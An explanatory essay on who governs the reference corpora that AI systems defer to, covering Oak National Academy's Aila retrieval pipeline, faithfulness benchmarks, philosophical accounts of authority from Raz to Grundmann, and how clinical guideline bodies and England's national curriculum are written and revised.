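# Who governs the reference sources that AI systems must defer to

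## How AI systems answer from a reference corpus

A reference corpus is a selected and maintained set of documents from which an AI system must draw its answers. Clinical guidelines, a national curriculum or a legal database can serve as one. Each corpus has a custodian that decides what it contains, such as a guideline committee, ministry, court archive or publisher. When the custodian rewrites a page, every system that answers from that page can start to give a different answer, even though the AI model hasn't changed. Other parties involved between the document and the user's screen have similar power over the answer.

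Developers make a language model by training it on large amounts of text. What the model can then state without retrieving a document is its built-in knowledge, which researchers call parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge is broad but has gaps. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen leading models on 2,104 hard factual questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, and the best model got 76.4% right. Built-in knowledge also stops at the most recent text used in training, and an institution that finds a mistake in it cannot fix the mistake by editing a page.

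Grounding is meant to get around these limits by making the model base its answer on supplied documents. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a corpus for passages relevant to the question and the model writes an answer from them.

### From lesson to answer in Aila

Aila is a free assistant that helps UK teachers plan lessons. Oak National Academy, a public body that publishes lessons for England's schools, launched it in September 2024. Oak's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, a transparency record of 17 December 2024, is the official account of how it works. A teacher types a subject, an age group or a title, and Aila drafts a plan section by section, with quizzes, slides and a worksheet.

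The corpus held about 10,000 lessons at the time of the record, and Oak National Academy put the total at 10,941 for 2024/25. Searle (2024) explains in *Understanding the 'Ai' in Aila* that the lessons are written by teachers and partner organisations, such as Raspberry Pi for computing. They all follow one rubric, which Clark, Benton and colleagues (2025) describe in *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* as a distillation of research on teaching and memory. So three groups can change what Aila produces: the lesson writers, whoever edits the rubric, and Oak's engineers, who load the lessons into Aila's own database. The engineers do no further cleaning, so an error in a published lesson carries over to Aila, and a correction presumably has to wait for the next reload.

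The next step is indexing. Many RAG systems split each document into short passages so that the search can return only the relevant ones. A careless split can separate a rule from its exception, such as a drug dose from the warning about kidney disease, and the model may then receive only the rule. Aila stores the parts of each lesson, such as quiz questions, common misconceptions and key learning points, in labelled fields. OpenAI software then converts the lesson data into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Whoever chooses the embedding software therefore decides, mostly without meaning to, which texts count as similar.

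Similarity search does not account for the order in which topics build on one another. In *How AI gets lesson planning wrong*, Roberts (2026) complains that AI tools capture little of how the parts of the national curriculum connect. Roberts, Oak's interim chief executive, proposes knowledge graphs, which map those connections. For instance, Pythagoras' theorem builds on earlier work on angles and triangles. Oak had mapped six subjects by June 2026. Such a map may well improve the lessons, but it also requires someone to make an editorial decision about which topics depend on which.

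When a teacher asks for a lesson on linear equations, Aila searches for the stored lessons whose embeddings are nearest to that of the request. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as arrows in space, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A second model, Cohere's Rerank, then scores each candidate against the request and sorts the list. The teacher sees the result and may choose one lesson as the basis for the new one, a step Oak calls content anchoring. A lesson that never ranks near the top is effectively missing from the corpus. Oak tests the application as a whole but does not evaluate Cohere's model separately, on the ground that the model plays only a small part.

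Aila now sends the language model the teacher's message, the chosen lesson, the draft so far and a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) together. According to Oak National Academy's *Aila FAQs* (2026), the prompt runs to 9,000 words. It describes what a good version of each section looks like, what voice to use and what suits pupils of a given age, and it includes a check for Americanisms. Clark and colleagues explain that for a lesson on cannabis, the prompt steers the model towards the official health curriculum for 11- to 16-year-olds. An edit to the prompt affects every plan, including plans on topics that Oak's lessons do not cover, so it has a wider reach than an edit to any one lesson in the corpus, which affects the teachers who build on that lesson.

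*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) studied Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. In one mode, the service's model searched the open web, and the prompt included a list of trusted sites to prefer. The researchers ran 287 questions with the list and again without it. Listed sites received 21% of citations with the list and 12% without it. In the other mode, the model received articles only from the service's own archive, and it cited only those. The study covered one service and one family of models, and the prompt did not forbid other sites. Still, it suggests that whoever selects the documents has more control over the answer than whoever writes a preference into the instructions.

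Aila then writes the lesson plan using a model that OpenAI built. In December 2024 this was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is probably out of date. According to Stanford University's *Release notes*, the university removed GPT-4o from its own AI services on 28 March 2026 because the vendor had deprecated it. On 28 September 2026 Oak National Academy said that it had built Aila to use "Chat GPT" and was evaluating other models, but did not give a version. Oak can switch supplier but cannot retrain the model, so OpenAI's training decisions affect the lesson plans, especially where Oak's corpus lacks material. Searle describes Aila as directed to put Oak's lessons ahead of general content from the internet, but this does not limit it to those lessons. Oak acknowledges that Aila also draws on the underlying model and advises teachers to check fast-changing topics carefully. Evrópuvefur's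 archive mode is stricter, and its model usually replies that it does not have enough information when the archive lacks the material for an answer.

A separate language model checks each section of an Aila lesson as it appears, without seeing the teacher's request or the prompt, and can attach a warning or stop the lesson. Clark and colleagues deliberately made it oversensitive. They note that it might block a lesson called "weapons of mass destruction" at the title, even though the finished lesson, on ethical and religious views for 15- and 16-year-olds, would have passed with a note of guidance. Urquhart (2026) explains in *Choosing AI for your school* that Oak treats some subjects, such as self-harm, as unsuitable for AI lesson generation at all. Whoever defines these categories can therefore remove an answer that the corpus fully supports.

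Citation is the last step, and systems differ in how precisely they do it. *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tests models on textbooks and instructs them to give a page reference for every statement. Aila cites less precisely, showing the teacher the similar Oak lessons it has found. Citations help readers check an answer, but the choice of what to cite can be unstable. Evrópuvefur's web search never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster, in 287 answers. A near-identical set-up with the same model and questions, run a few days apart, cited RÚV 50 times with the list of trusted sites and 50 times without it. Einarsson and colleagues could find only two differences, the timing and the format in which they collected the citations.

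Teachers can change anything Aila produces before it reaches pupils. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* summarises a ten-week trial in which many teachers adapted Aila's output before it was ready for class. Teachers in the trial used Aila for only about 7% of lessons in an average week, and many preferred other AI tools.

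Oak has since made its corpus available in those other tools. Oak National Academy's *Bring Oak’s curriculum into your AI tools* describes a plugin that lets teachers connect the lessons to ChatGPT or to Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Oak supplies the lessons, source links and search tools. The AI provider interprets the request, decides when to consult Oak's material and combines the results into a response. Oak states that it does not endorse these responses. It still controls the text, but gives up most of the other control it has with Aila.

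### Faithful answers and true answers

An answer is faithful when it agrees with the supplied documents, whether or not the documents are true. *GRACE* (2026) gives an exact definition for models that reason in steps. A step is faithful if every claim it introduces is either directly supported by the documents or validly deduced from them.

Evrópuvefur's archive, for example, dates from 2011 to 2013 and has not been updated since. An accurate article from 2012 would count the United Kingdom among the EU's member states. If a model relied on that article in 2026 and answered that the United Kingdom is a member, its answer would be faithful to the source but false, since the country left in 2020. A model that disregarded the article and used its built-in knowledge would give the true answer, but it would be unfaithful to the source.

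An institution may want the first kind of model all the same. It can trace a faithful error to a page and fix the page, whereas it can do little about a lucky guess. Deference means giving a source's statement more weight than one's own judgement would give it, up to following it outright, and an AI system can come under a requirement to defer in four ways:

- A law can demand or reward adherence to a particular source.
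- A publisher can make adherence a condition of the licence under which it supplies its text.
- The organisation that deploys the system can write the requirement into the instructions, as Oak does when it tells Aila to put its lessons first.
- The model's developer can train for it, by rewarding answers that stay with the supplied text, which is the aim of *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025).

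Training a model to bring its answers into line with retrieved text can introduce errors. In one case study from *FAITH* (2026), which trains a model this way, the first answer was correct, but a misleading passage contradicted it and the final answer was wrong.

### What faithfulness benchmarks reward

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard tests with published scores. A prominent benchmark gives developers a reason to train for what it measures. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) is a prominent benchmark for faithfulness. Each of its 1,719 examples contains a document of up to about 20,000 words, a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. Roughly half the documents concern medicine or law.

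The test changed in December 2025 and is now one of four in Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, runs the leaderboard. Version 2 keeps the old examples but uses new judges, the language models Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. A response passes only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. The judges also fail answers that are too vague to be useful, because a model could otherwise score well by claiming almost nothing. On 320 responses that people had also rated, Cheng and colleagues found that the two judges agreed with the human verdict 76% and 72% of the time.

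Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score in that paper, at 74.2%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored lower on grounding (69.0%) but higher on built-in knowledge (76.4% against 63.2%), so a model can apparently gain knowledge without getting better at keeping to a document. In March 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that GPT-5.2 was in the lead with 76.17%.

A model loses no points on this test for repeating an error in the document. If anything, it would lose points for silently correcting the error from its built-in knowledge, because the document wouldn't support the correction. One of the three parts of FaithEval, a benchmark that Ming and colleagues published in 2024, deliberately uses documents that contradict common sense or well-known facts. The model should give answers that match the document, as *HalluLens* (2025) puts it, "even if those answers are not necessarily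 factually accurate". The other two parts test whether the model replies "unknown" when the document lacks the answer and whether it reports the conflict when two documents disagree.

Evaluators use different parts. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety and security tests, includes all three, so a model earns credit for following a false premise. *Thomson* (2026) uses only the two parts on restraint and relates them to legal practice, where case files are often incomplete and search results contradict one another.

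More recent work emphasises restraint. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) gives a model the same question with two contexts, one that contains the key information and one that lacks it. A faithful model answers in the first case and abstains in the second. A correct answer in the second case counts as a failure, because it may well have come from built-in knowledge. *When Context Misleads* (2026) assumes that faithfulness and factual accuracy are in tension, and its method adjusts the model's output during generation according to which of the two the request calls for.

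## What makes a source authoritative

Whether a request calls for faithfulness to a document or for factual accuracy depends largely on the document's standing. A model that repeats a dangerous drug dose from a handbook misleads someone about medicine, but repeating the speed limit from a traffic statute can't mislead in the same way, because the statute sets the limit. *A Few Words on Authority* quotes a related distinction from Barden and Murphy's book on law between a ruler, who is "in authority" because he has the right to command, and an expert, who is "an authority" because she is worthy of belief, though not infallible. Reference corpora need another category, since a school syllabus is neither a law for the general public nor a report of research.

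### Binding authority, expert authority and prescribed content

A text has binding authority on a question when the text itself settles the answer. If a valid statute sets a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, the limit is 30, and it would have been 20 if the legislature had written 20. A text is valid only if the right body passed it by the right procedure, it is in force on the date in question, and it covers the people and place concerned.

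A source has expert authority when its statements are good evidence about facts that do not depend on it. For example, too much paracetamol would damage the liver even if every pharmacology handbook omitted the warning.

Prescribed content is what an institution has decided must be taught or done. A history curriculum resembles a statute in that it sets what schools must teach 12-year-olds about the Tudors, but it does not determine what happened under the Tudors. A historian who thinks the selection is misguided or partly false can still report its contents correctly.

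It helps to consider what would change if a source's custodian rewrote the text. A new version of the traffic statute would change the correct answer about the speed limit. Rewriting the handbook would make it more or less accurate, but the facts about the liver would stay the same. A revised curriculum would change what teachers have to teach about the Tudors without changing what happened.

A text is therefore authoritative only on particular questions, and most documents mix different kinds of authority. A statute that bans a chemical may open with a finding that the chemical causes cancer. The ban is legally binding, but the finding is only as good as the evidence for it. A clinical guideline usually combines a summary of trials, which has expert authority, with a recommended practice for a particular health service, which is prescribed content. If a regulator makes the practice compulsory,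 it also becomes legally binding. England's national curriculum is prescribed content that many state schools must teach by law, but its factual statements are only as reliable as the scholarship its drafters used.

### Four hard cases

The US Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 let a party apply for an appeal "not less than 7 days" after a court's order. Taken literally, the clause made people wait a week and then set no deadline, though Congress had plainly wanted one. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit treated "less" as a slip for "more". The Seventh Circuit applied the words as written, and Congress rewrote the clause in 2009. The courts disagreed about whether the words were binding or the decision they were supposed to record, so the idea of binding authority doesn't settle which court was right. Before 2009, a good answer to "what is the deadline?" would have given the text,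 the apparent mistake and the rulings, without silently replacing "less" with "more", because that correction was a judge's job.

Legal publishers often print a short summary above a judgment. If the summary gives a tenant's notice period as two months and the judgment gives it as one, the judgment is binding. The summary has only expert authority, as evidence of what the judges decided, and in this case it is wrong. But a retrieval system that splits documents into passages may fetch the summary without the judgment. The answer would then match a document in the corpus but misstate the law, even though no court had made an error.

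Suppose drug B prevents slightly more strokes than drug A at ten times the price, and a guideline committee recommends starting with A. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for England's health service, weighs cost alongside clinical evidence. The recommendation isn't false, since it doesn't claim that A works better, and it misleads only those who take it for a medical finding. Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, warns that what people offer as expert opinion often includes elements from outside the expert's field, such as values. Cardiologists' expertise in strokes doesn't extend to how much a health service should pay to prevent one. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, discusses the philosopher Mikkel Gerken's proposal that experts who speak outside their field should qualify what they say if listeners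 might take it for expert testimony. A committee could follow that advice by marking the recommendations that depended on price, so that a patient who pays for her own medicine could choose B without disputing the clinical evidence.

School chemistry courses commonly teach that electrons circle the nucleus in shells, a model that physicists abandoned in the 1920s. An assistant such as Aila does its job when it drafts that lesson for 14-year-olds, and it is true that the course teaches shells. The simplification is deliberate, and correcting it in every lesson would defeat its purpose. But a pupil who asks whether electrons really move like that is no longer asking what the course teaches.

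### Raz on why anyone should follow an authority

None of this explains why a person should follow a source when it conflicts with her own judgement. Most later writers start from the answer given by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he describes the problem as how "subjecting one's will to that of another" could be justified. His solution, the service conception, which he had set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), holds that authorities earn their standing by helping people do what they already had reason to do.

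Its core is the normal justification thesis. Someone has legitimate authority over a person if she is likely to conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by accepting the authority's directives as binding, and trying to follow them, than by acting on those reasons directly. A skier, for example, has good reason to avoid avalanches. If she avoids more of them by respecting the mountain patrol's closures than by judging the snow herself, the patrol has authority over her on which slopes to ski. The companion dependence thesis holds that the patrol should base its closures on reasons that apply to skiers, such as loose snow, and not on which lifts make money.

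Under the pre-emption thesis, the skier should let a closure replace her own weighing of those reasons, not add it to them as one more consideration. Part of Raz's case is that adding it would count some reasons twice. The patrol has already taken the loose snow into account, so a skier who weighs both the closure and the loose snow counts the snow twice.

Raz also argues from error rates. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls this the Track Record Argument. Suppose that over some range of cases a person makes more mistakes than the authority does, and that she forms her own view first and then gives the authority's view some extra weight. She errs only as often as the authority in cases where the extra weight leads her to adopt its view, but at her own higher rate in cases where she still overrules it. She matches the authority's record only if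 she lets its judgement replace hers every time. Raz assumes that she has no other relevant information, and this condition matters a good deal.

*The Limits of Razian Authority* examines the complaint that Raz's account of authority justifies too much. In Scott Hershovitz's version, a rational and expert dictator would pass Raz's test, because it measures how well people do by obeying and ignores how the ruler came to power. The essay finds this objection stronger than the charge that Raz sets no limits on what an authority may command, since he does set some. The objection also applies to guideline committees. A committee's knowledge of strokes may well justify deferring to it on that subject, but it doesn't show that its members are the right people to decide how much weight to give to avoiding a stroke.

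Another worry is that people may not be able to tell when an authority meets the test. Raz requires that they be able to know that an authority is legitimate, and Placani criticises his account on that ground in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Margaret Martin goes further and argues that the normal justification and pre-emption theses undermine each other, a charge that *Can Raz's Pre-Emption Thesis Survive* (2021) discusses. They might do so in the skier's case, because she can't find out whether the patrol judges snow better than she does if she has stopped judging it herself. But she could count avalanches on open and closed slopes at the end of the season, which doesn't require her to second-guess any particular closure.

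*Second-Order Reasons* (1989) takes a middle position. It argues that people in institutions commonly rely on reasons that guide how they decide but, unlike Raz's, still let them take the underlying considerations into account. To use such reasons well, they need some familiarity with the values at stake, and often a great deal. That seems closer to how an experienced doctor uses a guideline.

### Zagzebski's extension to belief

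Raz wrote mainly about what to do, and Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher of knowledge and religion, extends his account to what to believe. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) restates her version of pre-emption, in which the fact that an authority believes something is a reason to believe it and replaces one's other relevant reasons.

Zagzebski offers two ways to justify treating someone as an authority. A person may judge conscientiously, using her faculties as well as she can to get at the truth, that she is more likely to reach a true belief by adopting the authority's belief than by working it out herself. Or she may judge that the authority's belief is more likely to survive her own future reflection. Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* (2012) adds a condition called content-independence, which requires that the person would have had reason to believe the opposite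 if the authority had believed it. A satellite navigation system can be an authority in this thin sense. Zagzebski agrees with Benjamin McMyler, one of her critics, that authority between people also involves a kind of trust that a navigation system can't supply.

Zagzebski draws part of her support from experiments that Lackey describes. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about 75% of the trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Zagzebski concludes that anyone who has identified an expert should follow the expert's advice every time.

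Arnon Keren accepts pre-emption but objects to this defence of it. An investor must either sell a share or keep it, but a believer can also suspend judgement. When the believer disagrees with the expert, suspending judgement at least spares him a false belief. Zagzebski answers that the expert can suspend judgement too, so copying the expert's verdict, including "inconclusive", still gives the better record. She concedes that someone who minds error more than he values truth could reasonably suspend judgement more often.

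Another critic, C. A. J. Coady, raised the problem that the people with power in an institution may not be the wise ones, which bears directly on custodians. Zagzebski agrees, and adds that when those in power lead an institution's reflection on its own structure, the process is strongly biased towards keeping them in power. She also allows a church member to conclude that the Church is no more likely than the member to be right about a particular teaching, although concluding this often would weaken the member's general trust. Most professionals probably treat a reference work in much the same way, relying on it in general but disputing an occasional page.

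### Lackey's case against pre-emption

Lackey thinks nobody should ever pre-empt. Her central objection runs roughly as follows:

1. If an authority's word replaces all of a person's other reasons on a topic, those reasons cannot count against it.
2. People sometimes hear outrageous things from those they take to be authorities. Lackey imagines a churchgoer whose trusted pastor tells her that women are morally inferior to men.
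3. On the pre-emption view, it would then be rational for her to believe the pastor, whatever evidence she has to the contrary.
4. It would not be rational, so the pre-emption view is false.

Zagzebski anticipated something like this. If a physician prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, the patient trusts her belief that the dose is too high more than her judgement that the physician is an authority, so she can stop treating the physician as one. Lackey replies that the patient can only see the prescription as absurd by comparing it with everything else she knows, which "just sounds like weighing". Sometimes nothing prompts a person to stop deferring. A woman who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that the group's teachings will survive her reflection, because the group formed the beliefs she reflects with. Zagzebski's appeal to future reflection looks especially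 vulnerable in this case.

Lackey also objects that a person who is not allowed to weigh evidence has no way to choose between two authorities who contradict each other, and that someone who eventually loses faith in an authority will have gathered little evidence of her own to fall back on.

She also attacks the Track Record Argument directly. Following an authority every time seems incompatible with withdrawing authority when the advice is outrageous. People could also follow an expert every time without replacing their own reasons. They could give the expert's word so much weight that it always outweighs their other reasons, and their track record would be the same. Finally, some policies would do better than constant obedience, such as following the authority except when one knows the authority is wrong.

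Whether a layperson gains by overruling an expert when he feels certain depends on how often he is right in those cases. Suppose an expert is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a layperson defers to her on all but the five where he feels certain she is wrong. If he is right about three of the five, he scores 91. If he is right about two, he scores 89. Raz's condition that no other relevant information is available rules out the first result, because a feeling of certainty that picked out the expert's errors would be relevant information. Raz's argument is therefore valid for the case he describes, but it leaves open how often laypeople are right when they feel certain.

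Lackey proposes replacing pre-emption with an expert-as-advisor model, in which the hearer weighs an expert's word as one piece of evidence among others. Her example is a trial where jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and reach their own verdict. If the experts' word settled the matter, the jurors would be largely superfluous. An advisor must also be able to give reasons. Lackey imagines an oncologist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer on a competent colleague's word alone, without having seen the test results. The oncologist may know that the diagnosis is correct, but she can't answer the patient's questions, and Lackey holds that this makes her assertion improper.

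Many people can't weigh expert evidence at all. John Hardwig argues that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, and the case of a juror who knows nothing about gunshot residue seems to support this. Lackey answers that the juror may still have good evidence about the witness's reliability. The witness's word may then carry so much weight that the juror is almost certain to agree.

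### A narrower kind of pre-emption

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends pre-emption but agrees with Lackey that Zagzebski's reply fails, because a reason that has lost all its weight cannot overturn the judgement that took that weight away. If a trustworthy colleague says that a red lamp is lighting some objects, the objects' red appearance is no longer evidence of their colour, and looking harder will not show that the colleague is mistaken.

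Grundmann's own argument has two premises. If a layperson combines the expert's judgement with evidence the expert has already considered, her conclusion will differ at least slightly from that judgement. The expert's judgement is probably the rational response to the evidence, so a conclusion that differs from it is probably irrational. She should therefore leave her own evidence out. Grundmann's example is a pupil who learns that Einstein overturned the everyday idea that two events either are simultaneous or aren't. Her ordinary experience of simultaneity gives her no reason to doubt this, because Einstein had that experience too.

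The argument holds only if the layperson has no reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relied on considerations from outside the field, or that the evidence permits more than one rational answer. Even then, pre-emption removes only her reasons within the expert's field. She can still use what she knows about other experts' opinions, for example, and a patient in pain can reject a brain scan that supposedly shows he isn't.

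Grundmann thus denies that the first step of Lackey's objection holds in all cases. He also disputes the assumption that outrageous statements should generally be rejected. For example, if a rope tied tightly round the equator were lengthened by 12 metres, it would stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, though most people expect the gap to be close to zero.

Many reference corpora fail Grundmann's conditions. A guideline committee has read the trials but hasn't met the patient, so a doctor's knowledge of the patient's allergy still counts in full. A recommendation that depended on price rests partly on considerations from outside medicine. Evrópuvefur's archive ends in 2013, so it could not have taken Britain's departure from the EU into account. Grundmann's version of pre-emption therefore doesn't support following an outdated page.

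Grundmann and Lackey still disagree about how much weight a layperson should give to their own reasons within the field when the expert has already considered them. Grundmann gives those reasons no weight, and Lackey gives them some, perhaps very little. Lackey's later *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* develops her objection using experts who exploit the people who defer to them. Hexsel replies with a more restricted thesis, on which people may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases, and argues that it does not leave them defenseless against such experts. For written sources, Grundmann's and Lackey's views seem to differ little in practice, because a reader can rarely be sure that all three of Grundmann's conditions hold.

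### Cognitive authority and link counts

Librarians face the same problem when they help readers choose whom to believe. Patrick Wilson, a philosopher who taught librarianship at Berkeley, addressed it in *Second-Hand Knowledge* (1983). People learn most of what they know from others, but they do not trust everyone equally. Wilson defined "cognitive authority" as influence on a person's thinking that the person accepts as proper because he believes the source is well informed. This authority varies in degree and by subject, so an accountant may have a great deal of it on tax and none on vaccines. It also varies by reader, so a newspaper can be an authority for one person and not for her neighbour. It is separate from expertise, since people may trust a crank and ignore a real expert.

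*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) cites Wilson and presents a benchmark of how well language models recognise authoritative sources. It measures the authority of 10,000 web domains by PageRank, an algorithm that scores a page by the links it receives from other important pages. It measures the authority of 22,000 basketball players, films and songs by the number of Wikipedia language editions that have an article on each.

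These are measures of fame. A song with articles in sixty languages is well known, but nobody consults it as a source. A single score for a whole web domain also ignores Wilson's idea of a sphere, because a newspaper's horoscopes get the same score as its election results. People link to pages for mockery or shopping, and a guideline keeps its old links after its committee withdraws it. Binding authority doesn't depend on popularity, since an obscure by-law binds the residents of its town even if no website links to it.

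A source's fame can still be a rough guide when little else is known about it. Yao and colleagues give the example of the Mayo Clinic disagreeing with some lifestyle blogs about whether drinking water with meals harms digestion. On their 120 yes-or-no test questions, answers were more accurate when a model first filtered the documents by how authoritative it judged them to be. This supports using such signals on the open web, but they add little inside a curated corpus, where one can usually look up who wrote a document, when, and with what powers.

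### When "the source is wrong" makes sense

An expert source can be wrong. A handbook's maximum dose, for example, is wrong if it poisons people, and a nurse or a patient may be the one who notices. Lackey and Grundmann could both accept that, but they disagree about when a nurse or patient is entitled to conclude that the handbook is wrong.

A valid statute cannot be wrong about the speed limit it sets. Someone who calls it wrong must mean something else, for example that the database holds an old version, that the council had no power to set the limit, or that 30 is too fast for a road outside a school. The first two objections dispute whether the text is the current law, while the third is a reason to change the law. A court's judgment, however, can be both mistaken and binding. A supreme court may misread a statute, and its ruling still decides the case even if lawyers criticize it for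 decades.

A complaint that prescribed content is wrong needs clarifying, because it can mean different things. "The curriculum is wrong about electrons" might mean that somebody has misreported the curriculum, which the ministry's published text can settle. It might mean that electrons don't behave as the lesson describes, which is a question for physicists that no ministry can settle. Or it might mean that 14-year-olds ought to learn something better. The ministry has the right to make that decision, but it may choose badly.

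## Who writes, corrects and withdraws what the corpora say

Even after someone shows that a source is wrong, an AI system that follows it faithfully will keep repeating the mistake until somebody with the power to edit the text agrees to change it. A nurse can email a publisher about a misprinted dose and may see it fixed within days, but someone who isn't a party to a lawsuit can't appeal the judgment, even if the judge badly misread the statute.

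### Clinical guidelines

The health secretary appoints NICE's chair and non-executive directors, but NICE itself chooses the committees that write its guidelines. It advertises for members and selects a committee chair, clinicians who know the condition and at least two lay members, usually patients or carers.

The committee first decides which questions the guideline will answer. Reviewers then search for relevant trials and grade how far the evidence can be trusted, while economists estimate what each treatment costs for every extra year of healthy life. The committee drafts recommendations from these reviews and relies on its members' experience where good trials are lacking. Registered organisations usually have about six weeks to comment on the draft, and NICE publishes its replies with the final version. The process commonly takes one to two years. NICE can correct a misprint on its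 website much faster, without consulting anyone.

Changing the substance can take longer still. In 2007 NICE recommended graded exercise therapy, a planned step-by-step increase in activity, for some people with chronic fatigue syndrome. Many patients said it made them worse, and two of them asked the High Court to quash the guideline but lost in 2009. In 2017 NICE proposed to leave the guideline unchanged, but after a consultation it decided to update it and appointed a new committee, whose draft of November 2020 dropped the therapy. NICE postponed the final version in August 2021, a day before it was due, because some medical bodies objected, and published it that October. The 2007 recommendation had remained NICE's official advice for the four years since the decision to update. The objectors believed that trials supported the therapy, so they would not have called the change a correction.

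An organisation that dislikes a NICE guideline can comment on the draft but cannot appeal against the final version. It can appeal against NICE's separate rulings on whether the health service should pay for a particular drug, if it can argue that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or drew an unreasonable conclusion from the evidence. Ministers can influence which drugs are approved without editing any recommendation. In December 2025 the UK government announced, as part of a drug-pricing deal with the United States, that NICE would raise the amount it normally accepts for a year of healthy life from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000, which allows more drugs to pass.

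The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), by contrast, is a private alliance of more than thirty American cancer centres, which supply most of the specialists on its guideline panels. NCCN reviews each guideline at least once a year and often issues several versions a year, so a new drug can appear in one within weeks of its approval. Companies, doctors and patients can send a panel evidence and request a change. The member centres comment on drafts, but the general public does not.

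NCCN's panels vote on recommendations, and each recommendation has a category. Category 1 means that at least 85% of the panel agrees and that strong evidence, such as a large randomised trial, supports the recommendation. Category 2A, the default, requires the same agreement but allows weaker evidence. Thejaswi Poonacha and Ronald Go counted the recommendations in ten NCCN guidelines in 2011 and found that 6% were category 1 and 83% were category 2A. Most of the recommendations were therefore the agreed opinion of specialists, which may be the best guide available for a rare cancer. An AI system that quotes a recommendation without its category doesn't show whether strong evidence supports it.

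The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. The health secretary appoints its voting members, fewer than twenty, normally to overlapping four-year terms so that no secretary fills the whole committee at once. Under the ordinary procedure, which held until the secretary dismissed every member in June 2025, work groups review the evidence for months and present it at a public meeting. Members declare their conflicts of interest, the public can speak, and the committee votes. The vote is advice that becomes official policy only if the CDC's director adopts it, and directors have occasionally refused to follow it. In September 2021 the committee voted against offering people Covid boosters on the basis of exposure to the virus at work, but the director recommended them anyway.

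ACIP can act quickly when a vaccine turns out to be harmful. In early 1999 it recommended routine use of RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. After reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction, the CDC advised doctors in July to suspend its use, and ACIP withdrew its recommendation in October. NICE has no standing committee that meets several times a year to vote on one schedule, but its longer process gives objectors more time.

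### Standards for conflicts of interest

All three bodies need experts on the treatments, and those experts often have ties to the manufacturers. The US Institute of Medicine addressed this in *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), which set eight standards on matters such as transparency, systematic reviews, outside comment and updating. On conflicts of interest, it advised that candidates disclose their interests before selection and sell any investments the guideline could affect. The chair should have no conflict, members with conflicts should be a minority, and funders should play no part in the writing.

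Few panels in a field like cancer could easily meet the limit on members. Aaron Mitchell and colleagues (2016) matched 125 NCCN guideline authors with a federal database of industry payments and found that 86% had received a payment in 2014. General payments, such as consulting fees and meals, averaged about $10,000 per author, and research payments averaged about $236,000. Leading oncologists run drug companies' trials as part of their work, so a panel without them would lose much of its expertise. But they are also choosing among products whose makers pay for their research. NCCN has responded by capping outside income rather than banning it.

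The 2011 standards are still a common reference point, but nobody enforces them. In 2015 the Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline producers, published nine principles that are stricter in one respect: nobody with a direct financial conflict should help decide the direction or strength of a recommendation. The US government ran a public database, the National Guideline Clearinghouse, which began to rate guidelines against the Institute's standards. It closed in July 2018 when its funding ended, and ECRI, a non-profit, opened a replacement later that year. A developer building a medical corpus can still look up how a guideline's authors handled their conflicts, but no general rule requires authors to handle them well.

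### The national curriculum in England

A minister is legally responsible for what England's national curriculum says. Under the *Education Act 2002*, the education secretary must revise it whenever he or she considers that "necessary or expedient", and sets out by order what schools must teach in each subject. The order can't set how many hours a topic gets.

Section 96 of the *Education Act 2002*, as amended, requires the minister to notify bodies that represent local authorities, school governors and teachers, and to give them a reasonable chance to submit evidence. The minister then publishes a draft with a summary of the responses, allows at least another month for comments, and may make the order "with or without modifications". The bodies consulted cannot veto the order, but either House of Parliament can annul it. The Act originally required the minister to refer proposals to the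 Qualifications and Curriculum Authority, a separate public body, which ran the consultation and reported back. Parliament later removed that step, and the minister now runs the consultation.

The current rewrite of the national curriculum shows how long this takes. Schools Week's *New curriculum to be introduced in 2028 as review published* reported that an independent review had recommended updating every subject's programme of study. The Royal Geographical Society told geographers to expect drafts in September 2026 and final texts in spring 2027 (*Society update on Department for Education curriculum review*). In October 2026, Tes' *National curriculum consultation delayed until 'later this year'* reported that the drafts would be late, and they appeared on 30 November. According to the Department for Education's *Education for all* (2026), the consultation closes on 7 February 2027, the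 final curriculum should follow that summer, and schools will start teaching it in September 2028.

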